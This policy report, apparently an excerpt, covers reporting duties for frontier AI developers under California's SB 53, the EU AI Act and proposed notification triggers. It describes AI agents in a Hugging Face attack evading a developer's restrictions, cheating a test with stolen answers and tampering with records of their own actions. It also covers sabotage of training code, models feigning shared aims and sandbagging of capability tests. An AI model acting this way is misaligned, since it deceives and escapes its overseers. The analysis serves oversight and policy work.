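4. a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

These laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing something the laws list, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

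Most of the definition therefore applies only after someone has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's best model, the developer would have no duty under these provisions to report the theft until someone was hurt. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even when they have caused no harm, since the government will usually learn of a mass-casualty event without a reporting rule.

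Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, so only the category on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena assessed whether it did in July 2026, when few details were available. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which may amount to deceiving the developer. But they may also just have used every means available to solve the task, and nobody had yet reported whether they tried to hide what they did. The exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking skill in a sealed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company.

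The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" was the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena observe that almost any gain in capability makes a model somewhat more dangerous, but an intrusion that does little financial damage falls far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

In August, Wijk and colleagues strengthened the case on deception when they found that many of the agents were interested in tampering with records of their own actions. This partly answers the question that Arnold and Llerena had to leave open. It is weaker evidence for the condition on catastrophic risk, although one could argue that an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents that nobody had instructed is exactly the kind of danger the legislators had in mind.

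Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The hearing took place before Wijk and colleagues published their findings. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

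The agency's interpretation may be legally correct, but it leaves the duty with little practical effect. A developer has to judge whether an event amounts to deception and whether it raises the chance of a catastrophe, and both judgements need the kind of investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure. This easier test would produce more reports, so they would set rapid deadlines only for the most severe events. For other events, a company could send a brief notice at first and a fuller account once it had dealt with the problem.

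A change has some political support. Mission Local reports that since the attack, OpenAI's leaders have called for a stronger SB 53, though they opposed California's earlier bill, SB 1047. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, likewise concludes that California will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. In Congress, the FRONTIER bill defines incidents by four triggers, three of which require no harm, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

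### Whether EU law covers a model that stays inside

The AI Act does not explicitly mention internal deployment, so whether the Act covers it depends on how several provisions combine. The Act applies to providers that put AI *systems* into service, but it mentions general-purpose *models* only when a provider places them on the market. Under the Act, a model is only the trained component, while a system also includes what makes the model usable, such as an interface, tools and connections to other software.

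Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises a legal memorandum by Matteo Pistillo, argues that the Act covers internal models. As Kwon and Casper note, the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use". A company that connects a model to its code and servers has built a system, and it puts that system into service when its staff start using it. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. If this argument is right, the duties on general-purpose models apply even though no customer has seen the model.

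The opposing argument starts from the Act's main text, which uses "putting into service" for systems but not for models. This suggests that legislators did not mean to regulate purely internal models. Recital 97 is part of the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the Act but does not create duties by itself. Developers could also rely on an exclusion for research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service.

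Apollo Research finds this unconvincing because frontier developers rarely use a bare model for real work. It reads the exclusion for testing as covering only what happens before any deployment, internal or external, but acknowledges that nobody has settled which activities the exclusion covers. The dispute then depends on where testing ends and use begins, which the American laws also leave open.

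A separate exemption covers models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Apollo Research thinks a developer could not claim it for a model that designs the company's next model, because the Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, and building the next product is the latter. Models built to study how deception arises, or to simulate how a fruit fly walks, would qualify. The Commission could still interpret the exemption more broadly to include very large research projects.

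A developer might also avoid the Act by letting only its employees in America use a model and keeping the results there. Every way Apollo Research identifies for the Act to cover internal use requires some connection with the EU, such as a system used there, staff based there or output used there. Large developers have European offices, so they would have to deny some of their own staff access to the model, and their access records would show it.

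The question became more pressing after OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI attributed the largest confirmed role to a model it used only for internal research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, responded that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house. That is sound advice for a company's lawyers, but an official who wants to use the Act to learn about internal models is in a weaker position, because an uncooperative developer can contest every step of the argument, including the one that depends on a recital.

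If the Act does apply, the code of practice adds duties, described by Kwon and Casper, that continue throughout a model's life. Companies that have signed the code must assess and reduce serious risks during development as well as after release. They must evaluate a model again when its training compute, inference compute or access to tools passes certain thresholds. They must also update their report on the model when its capabilities change materially, for example because it has gained new tools.

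These triggers suit a model that changes every week much better than a fixed schedule does, but the company itself judges when they have been met. It must reassess when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that changes have materially undermined its earlier case for the model's safety. The code also lets each company define its own levels of risk, so a company could treat internal use as a low-risk setting that needs fewer safeguards. The detailed report on a model is not due until the model enters the market, so for a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect officials to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's procedures.

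The code's rules on incidents are broader than the American ones. They cover serious cybersecurity breaches at any stage of a model's life, including before release, whether or not anyone is killed or injured. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify if the Act covers the model behind it. European officials could therefore be entitled to a report on an American incident that Californian officials consider too minor to be covered by their own law.

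### What developers check voluntarily

Some developers already review a model before their staff start to rely on it, although there is little public evidence of this. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the model's reckless shortcuts, but such a review would still make notification easy. The company has to set a decision date and collect its test results beforehand, so it could send an authority a short notice on the day it decides.

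OpenAI's best-known step was to withdraw its long-running model after internal use had begun. Transformer quotes Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the company improved its safeguards before it resumed using the model internally. It also quotes another employee, who writes under the name Roon and thought it boded well that OpenAI had taken down a "well loved system" even though this slowed its own progress. Both were praising their employer. But if OpenAI worked more slowly without the model, as Roon's remark implies, the company had been relying on it and not merely testing it.

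Voluntary reports also go out of date. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report focused on Claude Opus 4.6, so it stopped being a good guide to the company's in-house models once staff began using Mythos Preview that month.

Under California's law, a company that writes checks like these into its published framework has to carry them out. This gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that promises a 24-hour internal review before each rollout can break the law by skipping one, while a developer that promises only to consider the risks faces much less legal risk. Legislators could remove this incentive by setting a minimum for all developers, such as a basic set of tests before a model goes into general internal use.

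### Choosing a trigger

Legislators have four main options for what triggers a notice of internal use: what the model does, how much it runs, how it performs in tests, or what it has permission to do. According to Kwon and Casper, a trigger based on the model's function generally matches the danger well but is hard for officials to verify, while a mechanical threshold is easier to verify but will sometimes cover the wrong models. A developer can game any of these triggers, so it helps to ask what traces the evasion would leave.

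#### What the model does

A law could require notice when a model does consequential work that the company relies on, such as writing production code or designing experiments. This comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "use". It would cover a model that helps build its successor, whatever the company calls the project.

A company can evade this trigger by calling the work a pilot. For example, it could keep a model in an "experimental" programme for a year while half of its engineers depended on the model. The simplest check is whether projects would slip if the company switched the model off. If they would, the model is in use. Officials could look for evidence in internal messages during an outage, the share of new code that came from the model, and staff complaints when access stopped. Most of that evidence is inside the company, so this trigger depends heavily on honest reporting or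 on someone with access to the records.

#### How much the model runs

Inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, can be measured without relying on anyone's description of the work. Suppose the threshold for notice is 10^21 operations in total. At about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would reach it after 1.25 billion tokens. Ten researchers who each use a million tokens a day would reach it in 125 days, and a thousand employees who each use ten million a day would reach it in three hours. A test with 1,200 agents, each using five million tokens, would use almost five times the threshold amount.

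The token counts are only illustrations, but they show the threshold's main strength, which is that it separates small tests from general use by a wide margin. It also covers very large tests, which a definition based on purpose would miss. Kwon and Casper add that the threshold limits how much a company can run a model before complying, and so limits exposure to theft or misuse during that period. The threshold's main weakness is that it does not measure danger directly. A model may pass it in a morning by summarising millions of documents, but stay far below it during an hour spent breaking into a bank.

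Reinforcement learning also generates billions of tokens, and the law has to exclude them, or almost every model will trigger a notice during training. That exclusion creates a loophole, because a company could set the model real programming tasks, grade its answers as part of training and keep the code. Officials could detect this if code from supposed training exercises turned up in the company's software. A developer could also split the work among several copies of a model, so the law should add their totals together. Officials could also check whether the computing time a company reports for training, testing and use roughly matches the time its chips were running.

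#### How the model performs in tests

A rule could instead require notice when a model passes a test of dangerous ability, such as completing a simulated attack on a corporate network. Officials would then hear only about models that gave cause for concern. Kwon and Casper suggest sophisticated deception, autonomous operation beyond set limits and advanced biological or chemical capabilities as possible triggers.

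If test results trigger the notice, developers have a reason to keep scores low. They could test an early checkpoint, give the model too little time or too few tools, or train it to do badly on the test. An outside tester might expose this by getting much higher scores from the same model. A gap in the testing record just before a rollout would also be suspicious. But an honest company can also test poorly by mistake. Anthropic, for example, found oversights late in its evaluations of Mythos Preview. A low score would therefore rarely prove an intention to deceive. Test results are probably more useful as part of a notice than as the trigger for one.

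#### What the model has permission to do

A permission lets a model do something specific on the company's computers, such as change production code, start a training run, use the internet without approval or read employees' credentials. A model with these permissions can do damage before anyone reads its output, though even a model without them can give bad advice. Permissions also give a notice rule a good date to use, because someone has to grant them and the computer normally records when.

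A company could avoid the trigger by leaving the formal permission with an employee who approves the model's changes without reading them. A record of the same employee approving hundreds of changes, each within seconds, would reveal this. The company could also let the model act through another AI system that already has the permission, so a rule should cover what the model can do through other software as well as what it can do directly.

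Mistakes are harder to deal with than evasion. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI meant to give internet access to the models in the incidents they disclosed in July, so a notification trigger based on intended permissions would not have revealed the danger. Only monitoring can show what a model could actually reach.

#### A combination

Permissions and inference compute work well together as triggers. A permission trigger covers a model with dangerous access even if it runs rarely, and a compute threshold covers a model that runs at scale in a supposedly sealed test. Companies record both in the ordinary course of business. A law could require a brief notice within, say, five days of whichever trigger was met first, and a further notice when the model's permissions or capabilities had grown by a set amount since the last one. At the current pace, the time horizon grows by about 3% in five days,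 compared with about 70% over the longest wait under quarterly reporting.

This would require more notices than the state laws do now. But the largest developers put perhaps a dozen new models a year into internal use, and they already have to record who has access to what. The harder task is listing the permissions that count, in the law or in agency rules, and revising the list as companies change how they work. According to Transformer, New York's law lets the state's financial regulator make rules. If that power extends far enough, the regulator could update such a list without returning to the legislature.

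## Requiring notice of unpublished research results

A developer could report every large training run and every new internal use of a model and still know something important that officials don't. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. In July, the company published two new attacks on encryption algorithms that it had found with the model. Notices about the training run and the start of internal use would have reached officials months earlier, and the discovery would not have prompted another notice. Some findings aren't tied to a particular model. A better training method may be a few lines of code that a researcher tests on small models, far below any compute threshold.

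Four kinds of finding could justify a notice of their own. They differ in who needs to be told first and in what can go wrong when the developer reports them.

| Finding | Who needs it first | What they could do | Main risk of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test shows that a model has a dangerous capability | Testing agencies and likely targets | Test the model, prepare defences | False alarms |
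| A new training method gets more from existing chips | Whoever sets compute thresholds | Lower the threshold | Rivals or spies copy the method |
| A scientific result weakens security | Owners of the affected systems | Replace or repair them | Attackers learn where to look |
| AI is speeding up AI research | Agencies that plan oversight | Prepare for faster progress | Companies manipulate the figures |

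### The encryption findings of 2026

One of the July attacks was on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The other was on a weakened research version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither attack affected any system in production. The next day, HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition to become an American standard.

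Claude took about a week to develop the attack on AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it worked, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. A legal deadline that ran from "discovery" could therefore start either when Claude developed the attack or weeks later, when the researchers were confident it worked.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to resist future quantum computers. One paper described a quantum method, found by an unreleased Claude model, for attacking some of the underlying mathematics. The method beats older ones only on problems far larger than those in use. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*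 (2026), reviewers said the necessary computer would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. Anthropic still became less confident in the long-term security of the two standards. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that the other three papers made the company more confident in a different type of lattice.

A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's call for faster encryption upgrades, which came two days later, concerned a different discovery from those in Anthropic's papers. The official declined to name the companies behind it, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carried the Journal's report. The public still doesn't know what the companies found. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and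 that it was "a big deal". He advised people to assume that it affects anything that relies on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two older methods that protect much of the internet. Cloudflare also moved its own upgrade deadline from 2029 to 2027, according to International Business Times' *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*.

| Finding | Who heard privately | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on HAWK and weakened AES | No published record | 28 July |
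| Lattice method | Several cryptographers on 16 November, the US government at some point before publication | 30 November |
| Discovery behind the NSA's warning | The US government and at least one affected company, by 2 December | 2 December, without details |

Nobody has published when the government learned of any of these findings, so the disclosure lag is unknown in all three cases. The NSA's warning does show that officials can give useful advice without revealing the finding behind it, because an organisation can replace its old encryption without knowing how the new attack works.

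### Telling the affected party first

Security researchers have long handled this situation through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, and the details come out after the maker has prepared a fix. In October 2026, for example, the developers of Bitcoin's main software confirmed a crash bug found by an AI scan, and released patches before anyone announced the bug.

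Encryption is harder to handle this way because a standard has thousands of users and no single owner who can fix it. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to new methods of exchanging keys, and a year longer for digital signatures, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Nobody can keep a discovery secret that long if everyone affected has to be told.

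Anthropic kept its lattice result quiet for less than two weeks. It gave the findings to several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, and researchers began to hear about them after a workshop at MIT. By 24 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was repeating rumours that a company had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. Elon Musk said he had heard the same from several people. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* quoted Ciaran Martin, formerly of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the companies' silence "a clown show". Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into the claims, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

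The rumours about Anthropic's result were wrong, and the company could have ended them with a one-sentence statement. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained a draft, asked why people like him had to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Hours before publication, two members of Congress were still asking for a classified briefing. A notification rule could partly address this by requiring the developer to agree in advance with the authority on a short public statement that lists the unaffected systems and can be used if the news leaks. In a case like the one behind the NSA's warning, though, even that list could help an attacker.

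The 21 cryptographers of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group offer to advise on how to disclose such findings. This is useful because few officials could judge a new attack on lattice-based cryptography without help. But the group's members serve in a personal capacity, and developers do not have to consult them.

Coordinated disclosure also requires an identifiable affected party. HAWK had designers who could be told, and Cloudflare knows which of its systems use RSA. When a model becomes much better at hacking in general, the possible victims include almost everyone with a computer, so an authority has to receive the notice on their behalf.

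### The 722 manuscripts

In September 2026, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved over 100 long-standing open mathematical problems after less than a month of training. It didn't say which problems, and some mathematicians complained that they couldn't check the claim. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation, and an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

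A day later, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a version that a computer could check step by step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Such a check can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the result is new or important.

OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians, which wanted AI companies to publish results promptly, along with the model, prompts and computing cost. The company released estimates of the computing power but not the prompts or the cost of each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quoted the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying that claims about solving problems with a single agent should count as unverified until others can use the model. Outsiders can check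 the proofs without the model, but they have to rely on OpenAI's account of how it produced them.

A duty to report every new result would have left officials with hundreds of papers on subjects such as number theory and operator algebras. Few have any bearing on security, and a regulator could not read them all. A single notice about the evaluation would be more useful. It could give the number of problems attempted and solved and the cost of a typical solution, and list separately any result that might weaken encryption or other security systems. OpenAI's September announcement was an early version of such a notice, but it was too vague for anyone to act on.

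### Announcing a new capability

An early proposal for reporting findings of this kind appeared in *Time* magazine in October 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, who later argued for regulating AI companies instead of models, asked developers to tell the public when they first observed a major new capability in a model still in development. Each company's safety plan would define which capabilities counted as major. Kokotajlo and Ball suggested that the government's AI safety institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

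The proposal's trigger is convenient because large developers already define dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra, which relied on the company's own scale of such capabilities, came close to following the proposal. But a company that writes the scale can set a high threshold for notice, or raise it when a model gets near. An authority could prevent this by setting a minimum list of capabilities that require notice. Hiding the company's name also offers less protection than it seems to, since only a handful of companies could have built the model.

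The timing of the notice is harder to set. Suppose a new model completes a simulated attack on a well-defended corporate network in one of ten attempts, and no earlier model has done it. The company's researchers would first read the record of the successful attempt to check whether the model found the answer online or exploited a fault in the scoring program, as the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to do. If the success looked real, the researchers would want to repeat it.

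Failing to repeat a result may be only weak evidence against it. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate is 10%, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that ten further attempts would all fail. Researchers would need 29 further attempts for a 95% chance of seeing another success. Even a low success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. At 1% per attempt, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

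Many first positive results are mistakes. Suppose developers run 200 tests for dangerous capabilities in a year, and the model has the capability in 10 of them. If the tests detect 80% of real capabilities and wrongly report a capability in 5% of the other cases, they produce 8 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones. Requiring a second positive result from each test would leave 6.4 correct alarms and about 0.5 false ones. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent, whereas a broken scoring program would give the same wrong answer twice.

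A company that has to report only confirmed results can put off confirming them. The law should therefore start the deadline at the first surprising score, even though a confirmed result is better evidence. The developer could have five days to send a notice marked "unconfirmed", unless it finds an error by then, and a month to report the results of further tests. In the example, officials would receive 17 or 18 notices a year, and about half would be wrong. That is tolerable if they use the early notices only to reserve testers and ask questions. They should wait for confirmation before warning the public, unless an attack is under way.

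Cryptographers have already had a false alarm of this kind, though it did not involve AI. In April 2024, the researcher Yilei Chen published a claim that quantum computers could efficiently solve an important lattice problem. Other experts took eight days to find the error, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. If an agency had ordered everyone to abandon lattice methods on the first day, it would have disrupted the upgrade over a mistake. The experts found the error that quickly because Chen had published his argument. A confidential notice would go to far fewer people, so the authority would need its own list of specialists to consult at short notice.

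### Training methods

A new training method matters to a regulator mainly because it makes compute thresholds out of date. The effect is easy to express:

E = C × g

Here C is the compute a developer uses, g is the efficiency gain over an older method, and E is the compute the older method would have needed to produce an equally good model. With a gain of 3, a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP produces a model that would previously have taken 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The new method puts the model below the EU's threshold instead of well above it.

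Officials need only g to correct for this, not the method, which may be very valuable. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a method that cuts the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run by two thirds would save a rival about $93 million. A leak would also be permanent. The contestants who copied the training technique that OpenAI's model posted to GitHub could keep using it after OpenAI closed the post.

The figure needs explanation, because a gain measured on small models may shrink or disappear on large ones. The gain also depends on the test researchers use to judge two models equally good. The figure is therefore a poor basis for a notice due within days. Developers could instead report their total gain once or twice a year, with a prompt notice only if the total had tripled since the last report.

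### How much of the research AI does

Models that can do AI research may produce many such methods, which is one reason policy groups want to know how much of that research the models already do. In October 2026, as DiMolfetta reported, Americans for Responsible Innovation released its plan to make companies disclose this, while a presidential task force was working out what the government should ask of developers. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also called for more government and public visibility into automated research. They are unsure whether it would ever be wise to slow AI development, but they want officials to be able to tell when automation becomes dangerous. They chose measures that would have few downsides if it never does.

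The task force seems more interested in incidents. Its head, Jay Clayton, has said it is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Reuters' *Le groupe de travail américain sur l'IA trace la voie* reported that one of its committees will develop early warnings for breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A steady rise in automated research would not obviously count as such a problem.

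Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The trade publication Help Net Security noted that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. These reports can't be used to compare the two companies, because Anthropic's measures a share of work and OpenAI's describes a level of ability.

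Neither figure shows how much faster research is going. A formula that engineers call Amdahl's law gives a rough idea:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/f)

Here s is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and f is how many times faster it does that part. If AI does 26% of the work ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.3 times as fast, because people still do the rest at their old speed. At 80%, it goes 3.6 times as fast, and at 95%, 6.9 times. The formula assumes that the company does the same work as before and that the share is measured in time, which may not be true of Anthropic's ratings. Still, it suggests that the share could climb for a year with little effect on the project's speed, and that officials could then have little time to react. Anthropic's share went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so an annual report would be too slow. Developers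 could add the figure to the quarterly summaries that the state laws already require.

A common definition matters because companies have reasons to distort the number in either direction. A high figure may impress investors, and Anthropic recently listed its shares, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. But if a high figure brought new legal duties, the same company would have a reason to undercount. An authority could ask each developer to time the same set of research tasks with and without AI, which would also measure the speed-up more directly than a share of work does.

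### The incentive not to test

A duty to report findings can make a developer less willing to look for them. OpenAI may already have held back on cryptography for other reasons. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff not to ask the company's models about breaking encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* attributed this account to The Information, a technology news site. OpenAI had not confirmed the message. The company had reportedly limited its cryptography research to people who needed to know, but had not stopped it.

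Chen's reported caution is understandable, since an attack that nobody has found cannot leak. But if a developer avoids looking for an attack, outsiders may find it first. In October 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Another firm, Wiz, found the same flaws separately.

A minimum set of required tests, as suggested for internal use, would reduce the incentive here too. Legislators could also require developers to report which tests they ran, whatever the outcome. In November, the cryptographer Chris Peikert similarly urged AI companies to publish failed attacks on encryption as well as successful ones, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Failed attacks help others judge which encryption methods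 are safe. If companies routinely report failures, a missing test is also easier to notice.

Required tests suit hacking or biology better than cryptography. A simulated network attack can show that a model is dangerous without harming anyone, but a successful test on a real encryption standard produces a working attack on it. For cryptography, it may be better to let companies decide whether to search for attacks, but require them to give prompt notice of anything they find. Peikert also wants academic cryptographers to have access to the strongest models. They would have less commercial reason to avoid searching, although each of them would be one more person who could leak the result.

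## What a notice should contain and who may read it

A notice can arrive on time and still contain too little to be useful. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires little more than a compute figure. The American state laws require a summary of the developer's own risk assessments but don't list what it has to cover. Two papers from 2026 suggest what to include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and three colleagues, sets out questions under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The other, a guide by Delaney and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also recommends that the company explain, with evidence, why its internal use of a model is acceptably safe.

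### What officials could learn from each item

The items in this table come from Charnock and colleagues, as do most of the risks.

| Item | What officials could conclude | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| *Capabilities* | | |
| Relation to the company's public models | Which safety training the model probably had, and which faults it may share | Product plans |
| Scores on tests of AI research and software work | Whether the model could speed up work on its successor | Little, since companies usually publish such scores at release |
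| Main differences from public models | Whether to send testers or brief defenders | Abilities that a thief would want |
| Share of in-house computing that goes to internal models | How far the company relies on them | Research strategy |
| *Usage* | | |
| Tasks | Whether the model works on training data, training code or safety tests | Private working methods |
| Time it works without human direction | How far a mistake could spread | Thin supervision |
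| Share of changes to training code that experts review | How easily sabotage could reach the next model | Thin supervision |
| *Safety mitigations* | | |
| Safeguards and monitoring | What the company relies on to stop the model | Where to look for weaknesses |
| Attempts to defeat the safeguards | Whether they work | The weaknesses themselves |
| Tests for deception and for awareness of being tested | How far to trust the other results | Bad publicity |
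| *Governance* | | |
| Prohibited uses and rules for staff | Whether the company has considered the obvious dangers | Little |
| Behaviours it watches for, and planned responses | What would make the company stop | Behaviours it does not watch for |
| Number and seniority of staff with access | The risk of theft or misuse by insiders | Whom a spy might approach |
| How the company reviews its rules | Whether they keep up with the model | Little |

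If a company can't supply everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: how the model differs from public ones, its safeguards, the behaviours the company watches for, and the share of changes to training code that experts review. They considered asking how long each model had been in use but ranked this lower. For a notification rule it should rank near the top, because officials can't tell whether a notice came late unless they know when use began. Delaney and colleagues don't list the date among their evidence either. The notice should also include the phone number of someone at the company who will answer at night. The date and the number would each take only one line.

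The papers disagree about which models belong in a notice. Charnock and colleagues include models already on sale if they do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code. Delaney and colleagues concentrate on systems that are riskier than anything the developer has released, whether because they are more capable, have fewer safeguards or were trained in a new way that makes hidden aims harder to rule out. The narrower definition reduces paperwork, but the company has to judge a system's risk before it knows whether to report the system. The wider definition is safer, because under the narrower one a model already on sale could arguably run much of a company's training process without appearing in a notice.

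Delaney and colleagues sort their evidence into means, motive and opportunity. A developer can argue that a model is unable to do serious harm, that it isn't inclined to, or that controls would stop it. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about ability to weaken as models improve. Arguments about controls are strongest if the company keeps trying to defeat its own controls. Motive should matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because some models act as if they share their developer's aims when they don't. An official can use these categories to decide when to review a model again. If a company argues only that the model is too weak to do serious harm, the notice needs a date for the next test.

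The guide applies the same three questions to employees who might steal or misuse a model. The answers would go into a separate confidential annex, because details of staff vetting and monitoring could help a malicious insider. Charnock and colleagues ask for much less here, mainly the approximate number of people with access and their seniority.

Delaney and colleagues also want each report to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and a reason for any missing evidence. METR gave such a reason for GPT-5 when it explained that the model's limited abilities made some sabotage tests unnecessary. Requiring a reason may be the most useful rule in either paper, because without it an official can't distinguish a test that the company skipped for a good reason from one that went badly.

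### Summaries and the data behind them

Suppose a company correctly reports that its new model completed 12% of 200 hacking tasks, down from 15% for its predecessor. An official would probably conclude that the new model is less dangerous.

The test records would show otherwise. The company tested the version it plans to sell, which refused 120 of the 200 tasks and completed 24 of the other 80, or 30%. The old model refused none and completed 30 of the 200. The company's engineers use a version of the new model that never refuses. If that version also completed 30% of the tasks the tested version refused, it would complete about 60 of the 200, twice as many as the old model.

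Readers could make similar mistakes with real summaries. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting internal models, cites Anthropic's February 2026 risk report as a public example of an inventory of internally used models. But the inventory groups models by name, so variants of Claude Opus 4.6 that customers never get apparently share an entry with the public version. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic's staff use the same product as everyone else.

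According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic also disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview. To interpret a survey like that, Delaney and colleagues would want to know how the questions defined the gain, who answered them and how long each answer took. The definition matters because a fourfold gain could mean that an engineer finishes one job four times as fast or supervises four slow jobs at once.

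The guide calls for a technical annex with the prompts, the scoring rules and the software around the model. Full transcripts would be better evidence, but a small agency could not read them all, and the transcript of a successful hacking test is a set of instructions for an attack. For most notices, it would be enough to give one line per test with the model version, its tools, its limits on time or tokens, and the number of attempts, successes and refusals. The developer should keep the transcripts in case officials ask for them to check these figures, which can be false as well as misleading.

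### One notice, written twice

Northmoor, an invented company, has given its staff a new model called Kestrel 4. A cautious lawyer might draft this notice:

> Northmoor has begun limited internal use of a next-generation model that performs better in several areas, including coding and cybersecurity. We assessed the model under our safety framework and consider the risks manageable. We have strong safeguards in place, and only authorised staff have access. We will continue to monitor the model closely.

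Every sentence may be true, but an official can do nothing with any of them except ask for more. A usable notice about the same model might read:

> On 3 March, 340 engineers outside the development team got access to Kestrel 4. They use it to write production code and run training experiments. It works for up to nine hours without human direction. In our tests, a version that does not refuse requests completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. Kestrel 3, which is on sale, succeeded in none of 10 attempts with refusals removed and the same tools and time. Kestrel 4 can change our training code. Experts review 35% of its changes. An automated monitor checks the rest, and it caught 41 of the 50 acts of sabotage that we planted to test it. The model has no direct internet access. We last tested this barrier on 12 February, using Kestrel 3. We have not yet tested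 Kestrel 4's knowledge of biology, but we expect results by 20 March. We will withdraw access if the model gets round a control. Our duty officer answers the number below at all hours.

An official can use the hacking result to decide whether to send testers. It is strong enough to justify reserving testers and briefing the cyber defence agency, but too weak to justify a public warning. If the two models were equally good, three successes in 20 attempts would all go to Kestrel 4 by chance about one time in ten.

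An official can use the figures on training code to estimate roughly how much sabotage would go undetected. If the experts catch all the sabotage in the 35% of changes they review, and the monitor misses 9 acts in 50 among the rest, about 12% of sabotaged changes go undetected (0.65 × 0.18). The official could ask Northmoor to have experts review 70% of changes until the monitor improves, which would cut the undetected share to about 5%. Both estimates assume that real sabotage would resemble the planted kind, so the official might also ask how Northmoor designed the test.

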